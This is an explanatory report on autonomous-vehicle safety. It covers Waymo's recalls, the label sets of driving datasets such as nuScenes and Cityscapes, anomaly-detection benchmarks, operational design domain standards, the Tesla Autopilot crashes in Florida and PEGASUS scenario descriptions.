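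Most of the failures in these recalls did not end in a crash, so crash rates don't capture them. The June and November filings list 24 entries into closed freeway lanes with no reported injuries, which add nothing to the injury rate. Even if such entries were fairly dangerous, they would barely reduce Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers. Suppose (the rates here are invented) that human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles and Waymo's cars have one, a reduction of 95 percent. If each closed-lane entry had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious crash, 24 of them would add about a quarter of a crash on average, and the reduction would fall to 94 percent.

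By the same numbers, if each entry lasts a mile, a mile in the closed lane is a million times as dangerous for a construction worker on the closed side of the cones as an average Waymo mile. The absence of injuries so far is only modestly reassuring. Even if the 24 entries were independent, having no injuries would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance of injury as high as 12 percent per entry. They were not fully independent, since several cars entered closed lanes on the same day, so the true limit is probably higher.

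These clusters also show how a fleet differs from a population of human drivers. When a person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may still read it correctly. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same, as happened with five cars in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison helps in judging the overall risk, but it doesn't remove the need for a repair. The DMV's order is consistent with both points, since it took Waymo's driverless cars off California's freeways but left them on its city streets.

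## Training datasets and objects outside their label sets

A driving system has to distinguish a police officer from other people in the road to obey the officer's hand signals. Whether it can depends partly on its training data, because a standard perception model can output only the classes labelled in that data. Robotaxi companies mostly keep their label sets private, but the makers of public research datasets have explained how they chose theirs.

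### From 23 classes to 10

nuScenes is a set of camera, lidar and radar recordings that *OmniScene* (2025) still describes as a standard benchmark. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, explain how they made it at the driving company nuTonomy. Over six months they drove two cars around Boston and Singapore, and from 15 hours of recordings they picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 seconds each. They looked for busy intersections, jaywalkers and rare objects such as ambulances and animals. About 12 percent of the labelled frames come from night-time and 19 percent from rain.

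Annotators drew boxes around objects of 23 classes. For the dataset's detection contest, the team merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 boxes, which left ten.

| Treatment | Original classes |
|---|---|
| Kept | Barrier, bicycle, car, construction vehicle, motorcycle, traffic cone, trailer, truck |
| Merged into "pedestrian" | Adult, child, construction worker, police officer |
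| Merged into "bus" | Rigid bus, articulated bus |
| Marked "void" | Ambulance, animal, bicycle rack, debris, personal mobility device, police vehicle, pushable or pullable object, stroller, wheelchair |

A detector trained on the ten classes would label a police officer "pedestrian", like everyone else on foot. It could not distinguish children from adults, who may behave differently at a crossing, and it would have no label for an ambulance or a wheelchair.

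The cutoff is sensible for a contest, since a score based on a handful of ambulances would mean little. But the number of boxes measures how much data there is to learn from, not how much harm a mistake would do. The team had looked for scenes with ambulances and animals, then dropped both classes. The omission becomes a safety problem only if someone designs a car around the ten classes without revisiting the list.

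Cityscapes, an older dataset of street photographs, labels every pixel with a class. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, defined 30 classes and kept 19 for their benchmark. They chose classes based on how often each appears, how useful it is, how much work it takes to label and whether it matches earlier datasets. Animals, luggage, buggies and movable bins went into "void", which training and scoring ignore. The team recorded in 50 cities, mostly in Germany, from spring to autumn, and avoided heavy rain and snow.

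The annotators' instructions class someone pushing a bicycle as a "person". Uber's software never gave that label to Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle when she was hit in Tempe. The instructions class a wheelchair user as a "rider", the same as a cyclist, so a planner that predicted every rider would follow the lane would be wrong about someone crossing the road in a wheelchair.

### Why a classifier has to pick a known class

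Suppose a classifier has the labels "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and gives an object raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and divides each result by their sum, 11.76. The probabilities are 63, 23 and 14 percent, which add up to 100 even if the object is a horse. The 63 percent is therefore best read as the probability that the object is a car, given that it is one of the three.

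A high probability does not show that the object is familiar either, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. If all three scores drop by 10, to −8, −9 and −9.5, every label fits much worse but the probabilities stay the same. An odd object can also produce unusually large scores. Tripling the original scores to 6, 3 and 1.5 raises the "car" probability to 94 percent. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a network trained on street scenes confidently labels a tiger "person".

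Models that draw boxes around objects can also miss an object entirely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *CODA* that such detectors usually learn to treat unlabelled objects as background. Missing an object may be worse than mislabelling it, because a planner will still avoid a horse labelled "car".

Li and colleagues built a dataset called CODA from 1,500 scenes in three existing datasets, including nuScenes. The scenes contain about 5,900 objects that could obstruct the car, and more than 90 percent of them belong to classes that common label sets leave out, such as dogs, strollers and traffic cones. The best detector had an average recall of 40.4 percent on the dataset it was built for and 12.8 percent on CODA. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter standards for how closely the detector's box must fit the object. An "open-world" detector,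 designed to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown", found 3.4 percent of the objects from new classes.

Missing labels explain only part of the drop. The detectors also did much worse on classes they were trained on, since CODA's cities and cameras differ from those in their training data. For the largest part of CODA, the team discarded objects that a strong detector could already find, which made the test harder by design. But this filtering doesn't account for most of the failure, since the detector that scored 12.8 percent overall scored 10.2 percent on that part.

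For the nuScenes part of CODA, Li and colleagues started from the boxes that annotators had already drawn around uncommon objects. Any developer who uses the ten-class version of nuScenes could do the same, because the dataset still includes the boxes for animals, debris and wheelchairs. These boxes show where a detector should have found something.

### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

One solution is to add a class for everything else, like the "other" class in Uber's software, but a model learns such a class only from the objects in its training images that happen to fit no other class. Anomaly detection instead keeps the known classes and separately scores how unfamiliar each part of the image looks. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system passes anything that scores above it to the planner as an unknown object.

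The simplest score for detecting unfamiliar objects uses the highest softmax probability, on the theory that it will be lower for those objects. Other methods compare the network's internal activations with those from its training images, or redraw the scene from the predicted labels and look for where the copy differs from the original. "Maximised entropy" uses pictures of unrelated objects to train the network to spread its probability evenly across its labels when an object is unfamiliar.

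Blum and colleagues tested several methods on Cityscapes images with objects pasted in and on relabelled photographs from Lost and Found, a 2016 dataset of small obstacles. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) places Lost and Found in the Stuttgart area. Its original labels were inconsistent, counting children as anomalies but not other people, so the team removed the scenes with children.

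*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. Its RoadAnomaly21 test has 100 images with 26 types of object that do not fit any Cityscapes class. Its RoadObstacle21 test has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle, and measures only whether a system detects something on the road, whatever it is.

The scores below are average precision or a close equivalent. They run from 0 to 100 and measure how well a method ranks anomalous pixels above normal ones. Random guessing gives a score roughly equal to the percentage of pixels that are anomalous.

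| Test | Random guessing | Softmax probability | Extra "void" class | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found photographs, 2019 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 34.3 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 85.5 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 85.1 |

On RoadAnomaly21, softmax probability did only twice as well as guessing. The extra class helped in two tests and hurt in the third. In the 2019 test, it also reduced the network's accuracy on the ordinary Cityscapes classes from about 80 to 70 percent.

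Maximised entropy, the best method in 2021, looks less impressive when scored on whole objects. Even when an overlap of just over a quarter counted as a success, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 and raised 151 false alarms, nearly one for every two images. A car processes many images a second and can ignore alarms that vanish in the next image, but persistent false alarms would still make it brake unnecessarily. The method also relies on the assumption that the practice objects resemble whatever the car will meet.

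Results can depend heavily on how researchers build the test. One of Blum and colleagues' methods scored 78.9 on objects pasted into street scenes in March 2019. It scored 41.9 in June, when the test used new objects and more realistic blur and lighting, and 4.3 on real photographs. The method may have been detecting signs of pasting as much as the objects.

More recent tests cover other sensors and conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces a test with varied weather, and *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov et al., 2025) introduces one for lidar. STU includes buckets, chairs and surfboards. It also has an ignored category, which includes lamps and parking meters, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025).

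Two standard methods did poorly on STU's validation recordings. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists an average precision of 6.94 for an ensemble (a group of separately trained networks) and 0.17 for a method that randomly switches off parts of one network. Guessing would score about 0.05, because anomalies are so small. *ReinSeg* (2026) counts 87,499 anomalous points among about 194 million in the same recordings. The ensemble would have to flag 37 percent of the normal points to catch 95 percent of the anomalous ones. At ReinSeg's proportions, that is about 870 normal points flagged for every anomalous point caught.

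Anomaly detection doesn't assume that every object belongs to a known class, but it still treats unfamiliar appearance as the sign of danger. A dump truck heading for an overpass with its bucket raised might look familiar. An anomaly score also doesn't indicate where an object will go next, so engineers need a separate rule for that, such as Uber's, which assumed that unknown objects would stay still.

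### Detecting filled space without naming it

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates the probability that something fills each one. The planner can then avoid the filled cubes even if the system has not classified what is in them.

The creators of Lost and Found had a similar aim. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, used two cameras 21 centimetres apart, which see the road from slightly different angles. For each small patch of the image, their software fits one surface that is roughly level, like a road, and another that is steep, like the side of a box. It reports an obstacle if

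ln p(image | steep surface) − ln p(image | level surface) > ln γ

where p measures how well each surface explains the two pictures, and γ is a threshold that engineers choose. A lower threshold catches more obstacles but raises more false alarms. The software then groups neighbouring obstacle points into upright boxes.

The team filmed 112 sequences with 37 types of obstacle, nine of which appear only in the test set. With an average of three false detections per image, the method detected about 40 percent of the obstacles' area. It could detect objects just 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away. A car braking at 7 m/s², Uber's old limit, can stop in that distance from about 37 mph, or from 30 mph if it takes half a second to react.

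Li and colleagues tried a related approach with lidar. Their software removes points at ground level and groups the remaining points into objects by position. On 309 scenes, it found 45 percent of the large unusual objects and 24 percent of the medium-sized ones, compared with 8 and 7 percent for a standard detector. However, the software also uses a network trained on Cityscapes to discard background such as roads, walls and poles. If that network mislabels a mattress as road, the software discards the mattress, so the closed label set can still cause it to miss objects.

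Occupancy prediction can detect objects without naming them, but designers still have to assume that hazards fill space and are large enough to detect. An open manhole is empty space, and a chain may be much thinner than the cubes used to represent the scene. Pinggera and colleagues treated objects lower than 5 centimetres as harmless, which would exclude a plank with nails in it. A system may also mistake a plastic bag for a hazard because it fills space.

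Some systems estimate how the filled space is moving, so the planner can project that movement forward. This would have helped with Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road. It would not help much with a dog standing at the kerb, because the system would make the same prediction for a cardboard box of the same size. Cruise's check for "occupied space" in San Francisco likewise reacted only once the pedestrian was in the lane.

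### Naming objects from text

Open-vocabulary models learn from captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of classes. One network turns pictures into lists of numbers and another does the same for text, and the two are trained so that a picture and its caption get similar numbers. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. On the road, such a model could compare part of the camera image with phrases such as "a mattress" or "a horse" and choose the closest match. Engineers can add a phrase without collecting and labelling new pictures.

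*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) combines a vision-language model with an existing anomaly detector. This improved average precision on RoadAnomaly21 by 6.4 points. The score for finding whole objects on RoadObstacle21 rose only from 69.8 to 70.1, but the best score in 2021 was 54.2. Researchers have clearly made progress, though some of it may be specific to these tests. Chan and colleagues warned from the start that researchers might design methods to suit their benchmark, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses test images from 2019 and 2021.

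Open-vocabulary models don't require engineers to fix the list of classes before training, but someone still has to write the phrases the model chooses from. A model that must choose one will mislabel any object that none of the phrases describes, whether there are three phrases or 200. A model that writes its own descriptions avoids this problem, but it can describe things that aren't there.

A correct label is also not enough to predict what the object will do. If the planner has no rule for horses, the label "horse" is little more useful than "unknown". Language models are trained on a lot of text about horses and may well predict that one could bolt, but the tests above measure only whether a method finds the object.

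### Driving models without hand-written categories

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests whether end-to-end models and other learned drivers can handle situations missing from their training data. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but the second contains one change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal in place of a pedestrian.

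The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8 percent on the changed routes. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data completed 95 percent of them, so nearly all were possible to drive. Some of the seven models use object categories, either because they also learn to draw boxes around objects or, in the case of PlanT 2.0, because it gets a list of objects from the simulator. But SimLingo, which drives from a single front camera and started from a vision-language model, had one of the largest drops, from 79 to 55 percent.

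Some of the failures resemble the crosswalk rule in Uber's software, except that nobody wrote them down:

- In CARLA's standard scenarios, emergency vehicles take the right of way from other traffic. When an ordinary car did so instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often.
- PlanT 2.0 drove around construction sites perfectly until the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. Its score then fell from 100 to 0, although it still had the exact positions of the objects.
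- When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87 percent of runs. It often described a car or cyclist that did not exist and tried to follow it.

The PlanT result is the most informative because the model did not have to recognise anything. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones, but not in response to blocked lanes in general, and better perception would not correct that.

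The models did better when they only had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar ahead, though scores for the four strongest models still fell by 7.2 percent on average. Two of the models responded more reliably to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, and one tended to draw its "pedestrian" box around the animal's legs.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real roads. CARLA has few objects and scenarios, and a company with millions of miles of recordings can train on far more varied data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can learn unstated assumptions from their data, but little evidence of how often a commercial robotaxi would act on one.

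More varied data should help, and Waymo has released some. Its *WOD-E2E* (2025) observes that existing tests for end-to-end driving mostly contain ordinary scenes. The dataset has about 12 hours of situations that each occur less than 0.03 percent of the time. If that figure refers to driving time, a car would need to drive for at least 40,000 hours to record 12 hours of any one of them. Dashcam videos are another source of rare events. But a person crossing in the middle of the block is probably too ordinary for a collection like Waymo's, and could still be missing from a model's training data.

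## Standards for writing down where a system may operate

A driving model that has learned nothing about snow can still be safe if its developers keep it out of snow. They write this kind of limit into the car's operational design domain (ODD).

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out PAS 1883, a British specification for ODDs. ISO developed it into an international standard, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023). The current edition of PAS 1883, BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), explains how to apply the ISO standard. In April 2025, the industry association ASAM released OpenODD, a data model and set of file formats, including spreadsheets (ASAM, 2025), that let software read an ODD. An earlier ASAM concept paper explains the reasoning behind OpenODD.

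### Attributes, ranges and combinations

PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 sort operating conditions into a hierarchy with three main branches.

| Branch | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things with a fixed location | Road types, lanes, junctions, road surface |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, light and connectivity | Rain, wind, fog, daylight, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Traffic density, types of road user, the car's own speed |

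Each branch divides into more specific attributes. To find standing water in PAS 1883, a developer goes from scenery to the drivable area, then to its surface and the condition of that surface. Standing water is a separate entry from "wet road" and "flooded roadways".

Many attributes have numerical ranges. Khastgir suggests calling rain light below 2.5 millimetres per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that. Developers also have to state the period and area over which they average the rainfall, because rain at the car's location can be much heavier than the average.

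A developer who includes an attribute also includes everything below it in the hierarchy. Someone who writes "rainfall" with no limit has therefore promised that the car can handle a cloudburst. ISO advises adding detail where the system needs it, such as "light rain only".

Some limits depend on each other. In ISO's example, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. As a logical rule, this is

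rain > 0 ⇒ speed ≤ 40 km/h

where ⇒ means "implies". Khastgir notes that a simple checklist may not capture such dependencies.

Combinations can also cause mistakes when developers use an ODD to select tests. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) gives the example of a car that cannot turn right at roundabouts. A search that rejects every scenario containing both a right turn and a roundabout would also reject a test the developers need, in which the car turns right at a T-junction and later turns left at a roundabout.

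### One robotaxi, two definitions

An ODD can be restrictive or permissive. In restrictive mode, anything the developers have not listed is outside the ODD. In permissive mode, anything they have not excluded is inside it, provided that it appears in the underlying taxonomy. Here is a simplified ODD for an invented urban robotaxi, written both ways:

| Attribute | Restrictive: only these are allowed | Permissive: only these are excluded |
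|---|---|---|
| Road type | Distributor and minor roads | All other road types |
| Road surface | Asphalt, dry or wet | Loose surfaces, ice |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h | Above 7.6 mm/h |
| Snowfall | | All |
| Light | Day, night and anything between | |
| Road users | All types in the taxonomy | |
| Speed | Up to 70 km/h, or 40 km/h in rain | Above 70 km/h, or above 40 km/h in rain |

Both versions allow the car to drive on a minor road on a drizzly evening. Neither mentions standing water, so the restrictive version excludes it, and the car should avoid it or stop. The permissive version includes it, along with flooded roadways, which the developers forgot to exclude.

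If a hazard is missing from the taxonomy as well, the answer depends on whose rules the developers follow. A fallen power line is one possible example:

| Unlisted item | Restrictive | Permissive, Connected Places Catapult | Permissive, ASAM concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing water (in the taxonomy) | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Fallen power line (not in the taxonomy) | Outside | Undefined | Outside, until someone adds it to the taxonomy |

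Under ASAM's permissive rule, updating the taxonomy can widen an ODD that nobody has edited. For example, ISO 34503 lists snowbanks as a type of road edge, but the older PAS 1883 does not. A permissive ODD written for PAS 1883 would allow snowbanks by default if it were read with ISO 34503. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends tying each ODD to one version of the taxonomy. It also suggests an "other" entry at every level, so that developers can explicitly include or exclude whatever the taxonomy leaves out.

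ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the general setting. This fits the definition of an ODD better, since engineers are unlikely to have designed a system specifically for something they did not foresee. However, restrictive mode can make a car unavailable for trivial reasons. If the robotaxi's developers had allowed rain but forgotten wet roads, the car would have to stop as soon as rain wet the road. An example checklist in PAS 1883 covers roads, lanes, surfaces and signs but not lighting, so a car that applied it restrictively could never drive, by day or night.

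Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 50 of every 1,000 trips encounter standing water, and that the water is dangerously deep on one of those 50. The restrictive version interrupts or diverts all 50 trips to keep one car out of deep water. The permissive version lets all 50 continue, so the passengers on the dangerous trip depend on some other safeguard. Stopping also has risks, especially in a traffic lane.

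Restrictive mode can also reduce safety if developers use the ODD to choose their tests. They would skip every scenario with standing water, although the cars will meet it on the road. ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, which should expose some of these omissions.

The developers could allow shallow water and exclude deep water, but they would need to specify a maximum depth. Khastgir reproduces two versions of an ODD from a trial at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The checklist allows standing water in "small depths only", without defining small. The written version allows standing water and sets no depth limit.

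Restricting where a system may operate reduces its availability. After a Waymo car drove into flood water in San Antonio in April 2026, the company temporarily suspended its robotaxi service in the city (TTNews, 2026).

### Where an omission lies

ASAM warns against confusing the ODD with the operational domain, the conditions the car actually meets. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, expresses the relationship mathematically. If the relevant attributes have sets of possible values D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₙ, the operational domain is every combination of those values:

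OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of combinations of conditions that satisfy the developers' written specification. Shakeri uses three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and records whether pedestrians are present, which gives six combinations. If a system may drive only on motorways without pedestrians, its ODD contains one of the six.

Adding water on the road as a third attribute, with the values none, shallow and deep, gives 18 combinations, three of which are motorways without pedestrians. If the specification still doesn't mention water, permissive mode allows all three. Developers can correct this omission in the specification by adding a line that excludes deep water.

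Without the third attribute, the combination "motorway, no pedestrians" describes all three situations, so no specification can allow the dry road and exclude the deep water, whichever mode it uses. Developers have to add water to the taxonomy before they can write that limit.

The formula therefore describes a model of the operational domain, and that model is only as complete as its list of attributes. Khastgir's taxonomy is open to additions for this reason, and ASAM accepts that no such list can be exhaustive. An ODD can still be complete relative to its taxonomy if it places every listed attribute inside or outside the ODD. This is useful, but it provides no evidence about fallen power lines if the taxonomy omits them.

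Comparing a car's ODD with a description of a city's conditions has the same limitation. In ASAM's example, the city's description includes cyclists, fog, snow and dense traffic. The car's ODD excludes cyclists and does not cover the other three, so the comparison correctly shows that the car should not drive itself there. If both descriptions had left out standing water, the comparison would have shown no conflict over it.

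### How a car detects that it has left its ODD

ISO distinguishes the target operational domain, where a company intends to deploy its cars, from the current operational domain, the conditions around one car now. The car has to compare its current conditions with its operational design domain (ODD). If it is about to leave the ODD, it should hand over to a person who is ready to drive, switch to a more limited mode or move to a minimal risk condition. It needs to predict the exit early enough to do this, but ISO 34503 does not specify how the car should monitor its conditions.

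The car can only compare the values it has. Shakeri defines the current operational domain by what the car's sensors measure, and gives the example of a vehicle with no smoke detector. If the software has no value for water depth, the check will give the same result on a dry road and a flooded one. Restrictive mode does not solve this problem, because a car that mistakes standing water for wet asphalt will record a permitted surface and keep going, even though the written definition excludes standing water.

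Some important attributes are difficult for a car to measure. PAS 1883 defines rain in millimetres per hour, but a car is more likely to detect the effect of rain on its cameras and lidar. The specification defines snowfall by how far a person can see. Developers need a substitute for each measurement, and if the substitute is inaccurate, the car may leave its ODD undetected.

A separate monitoring system cannot guarantee that a car will detect every departure from its operational design domain (ODD), because designers also have to decide what the monitor should detect. Connected Places Catapult gives the extreme example of an asteroid landing on a highway. No reasonable regulator would require every car to recognise this as a departure from its ODD, so some risk always remains. The organisation's report also proposes that an ODD should contain only conditions that developers can predict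 before the car commits to entering them. Under this rule, developers could reasonably exclude night driving, but they could not allow multi-lane highways while excluding being overtaken, since another driver could overtake at any moment.

Companies can do part of the checking outside the car. The NDS Association, which publishes a standard for digital maps, describes a server that combines data from roads and fleets with human supervision. The server marks roads or lanes as "ALLOWED" or "PROHIBITED", and the car checks the mark before it starts driving itself. The server may have data on a flood beyond the range of the car's sensors, but only if someone or something has reported it.

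Detecting a hazard is also not enough if the software doesn't treat it as a reason to stop, as happened with the Waymo car in San Antonio.

### Tesla's written limit and two crossing trucks

A limit that is easy to check can also fail. Two drivers died in Florida while using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires constant human supervision, so it is not an ADS. Tesla's manuals restricted its steering function to limited-access highways, where vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but the cars allowed drivers to use it on other roads.

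On May 7, 2016, near Williston, a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it. According to the NTSB's report, the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

On March 1, 2019, in Delray Beach, a truck pulled out of a private driveway across the path of a Tesla Model 3. The driver had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before the crash, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for nearly 8 seconds before impact. The car hit the truck's trailer at about 69 mph, where the limit was 55 mph, and went underneath it.

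Neither car braked for the truck, and the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed their collision warning and automatic braking to respond to crossing traffic. This design makes some sense for a system confined to limited-access highways, where trucks rarely cross, but drivers could also use Autopilot on roads with driveways and intersections. On those roads, the written limit no longer protected them, and the car had no automatic response to crossing traffic.

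The NTSB attributed both crashes to the truck drivers' failure to yield and the car drivers' inattention, which it linked to overreliance on Autopilot. It also criticised a design that allowed drivers to stop paying attention. After Williston, it recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions for which they had designed them. In its Delray Beach report, it listed Tesla's failure to do this as a contributing factor.

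Tesla replied that ODD limits do not apply to this kind of driver assistance because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. The driver is responsible for supervising Autopilot, but this means the written limit works only if the driver knows it, recognises the type of road and chooses to comply. PAS 1883 takes the opposite position, although it is mainly about more automated systems. Khastgir notes that drivers should not be able to switch on a driver-assistance feature when its ODD conditions are not met. A car with satellite positioning and a suitable map could check at least the type of road.

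In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update added alerts and further checks on drivers who used the steering function outside controlled-access highways, but it did not restrict the function to those highways. NHTSA began reviewing the remedy in April 2024 after further crashes. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

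The newer standards may make such limits easier to enforce. OpenODD covers driver-assistance systems as well as ADSs, so a manufacturer could put Autopilot's road limit in a file that the car reads before switching the feature on. But the format doesn't require manufacturers to block the feature on roads outside that limit.

### Deriving limits from scenarios and data

Experts usually set the limits of an operational design domain (ODD) by judgement. They can also derive them from scenarios or recorded driving, or describe them with probabilities.

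In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) propose a method for autonomous farm machines. Developers start with a use case, such as seeding or threshing, and derive from it an operational design domain (ODD) and a set of scenarios with parameter ranges. They build the scenarios in seven layers. Six come from PEGASUS, a method for testing automated driving that draws its scenarios from traffic recordings and expert knowledge. The seventh represents the farm work itself. The developers then repeatedly check the ODD against the scenarios and revise both. For example, if a scenario includes a muddy slope but the ODD has no entry for mud, the check reveals the omission.

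Felske and colleagues demonstrate the method on constructed examples, which can show how the checking works but not how many conditions it would miss on a real farm. The main weakness is that the ODD and the scenarios come from the same use case. If whoever wrote the use case forgot about ditches, both may omit them, and comparing the two would not reveal the gap.

Felske and colleagues also describe a NATO standard that expresses operating limits as probabilities. It combines data on soil, slopes, weather and obstacles with a vehicle model to estimate the vehicle's chance of crossing a piece of land. Engineers can label each terrain input as measured, inferred or notional, which distinguishes limits based on measurements from those based on guesses. A road ODD could use the same labels for flood depth or visibility.

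Waymo's interim limits on driving where floods are likely also depend on risk. A simple version of such a rule would exclude a road whenever

P(flood | place, time, forecast) > τ

where P is the estimated probability of a flood given those three facts, and τ is the highest risk the company will accept. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA does not give the company's threshold or its method of estimating the risk. With an invented threshold of 1 in 10,000, a low-lying road might be open on a dry morning and closed during a storm. This rule can protect a car before its sensors detect any water, but it still needs an attribute for flooding and data about where floods happen.

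ASAM's concept paper allows ODDs to include probability and uncertainty, but requires every situation to be either inside or outside the boundary, so a probability has to be turned into a decision using the threshold τ. Choosing τ involves the same trade-off as the two modes, because a low threshold makes the service less available and a high one exposes it to more floods.

Limits taken directly from driving records tend to repeat the gaps in those records. Suppose a company records the temperature on n independent trips and sets its ODD limits at the lowest and highest values. If the next trip comes from the same mix of places and seasons, the chance that its temperature falls outside those limits is

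2 / (n + 1)

because each of the n + 1 temperatures is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. With 999 recorded trips, the chance is 0.2 percent. This is reassuring only while the mix stays the same. A company that recorded every trip in Phoenix and then moved to Minneapolis could expect to leave the range often in its first winter.

Trips cover combinations of conditions much more slowly than individual conditions. Ten attributes with five ranges each produce 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. A million trips, even if each had a different combination, would cover only about a tenth of them. The company then has to decide whether to allow combinations it has never recorded, such as heavy rain at night on a steep road. If it allows them because each condition has occurred separately, it is making a permissive assumption. If it excludes them, its cars may have to stop frequently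 for harmless combinations.

An ODD derived from driving data also omits any attribute that nobody recorded. If a company's logs contain only rain, road type and speed, its cars could drive through standing water hundreds of times and the ODD still wouldn't mention it. A company that does record water depth can create another gap by keeping its cars away from floods. This protects passengers, but the fleet then collects little evidence about how newer software would handle a flooded road. The company would have to get that evidence in simulation or on a closed course before reopening those roads.

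## Scenario libraries and what their coverage figures mean

To simulate a flooded road, engineers first need a description of the flood, including how deep the water is and how fast the traffic is moving. Developers store such descriptions in scenario libraries and report coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that their tests have exercised. Coverage depends on who defined the set and what they left out, so a figure of 100 percent does not mean that the tests included every situation a vehicle could encounter.

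### The layers of a road scene

PEGASUS was a German research project that developed a method for testing automated cars on motorways. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019, cost about €34.5 million and had 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Volkswagen and Bosch. Its example system could follow traffic, change lanes and brake in an emergency at up to 130 km/h. Hungar (2018), in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions*, lists entering or leaving the motorway, slippery roads and bad weather as things such a system did not have to handle.

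The project described each road scene in layers. The idea began with four layers in earlier research and grew to six. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended it to cities:

| Layer | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and permanent traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, signs |
| 2 | Roadside structures | Buildings, guardrails, street lamps |
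| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings, a fallen tree |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, a tree as it falls |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, ice |
| 6 | Digital information | State of traffic lights, messages between vehicles |

Scholtes and colleagues call their list of examples incomplete. They also restrict the layers to what an observer could physically detect and exclude expected behaviour. This keeps a rule such as "pedestrians cross at crosswalks" out of the scene description, but engineers can still assume it when they decide which behaviours to test.

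For example, in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) of Torc Robotics used the PEGASUS layers to derive 21 behaviours that a system should demonstrate. Their motorway category has only vehicles in layer 4, and "Crosswalk / VRU Avoidance" (VRU means vulnerable road user) appears only under urban driving. The list therefore has no specific entry for a driver standing beside a broken-down car on a motorway, although the general entry for emergency braking might cover the case. Shinde and colleagues stress that their list is illustrative and incomplete.

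### One cut-in at three levels of detail

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines three levels of scenario. A functional scenario describes events in words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of numbers, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range, so that a simulator can run it. Hungar uses a cut-in as his example. The values in the last row are invented but lie within his ranges.

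| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car approaches in the left lane, overtakes the automated car and moves into the right lane in front of it |
| Logical | The gap between them is 1 to 10 metres. The other car is between 5 m/s slower and 2 m/s faster, and is halfway across the lane marking 0.5 to 4 seconds after reaching it |
| Concrete | The gap is 9 metres. The automated car is doing 30 m/s and the other car 26 m/s, and the other car is halfway across after 2 seconds |

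In the concrete version, the automated car closes the gap at 4 m/s and would hit the other car after 2.25 seconds. If it brakes at 7 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 1.1 metres while it slows to the other car's speed, so it has to start braking within about 2 seconds.

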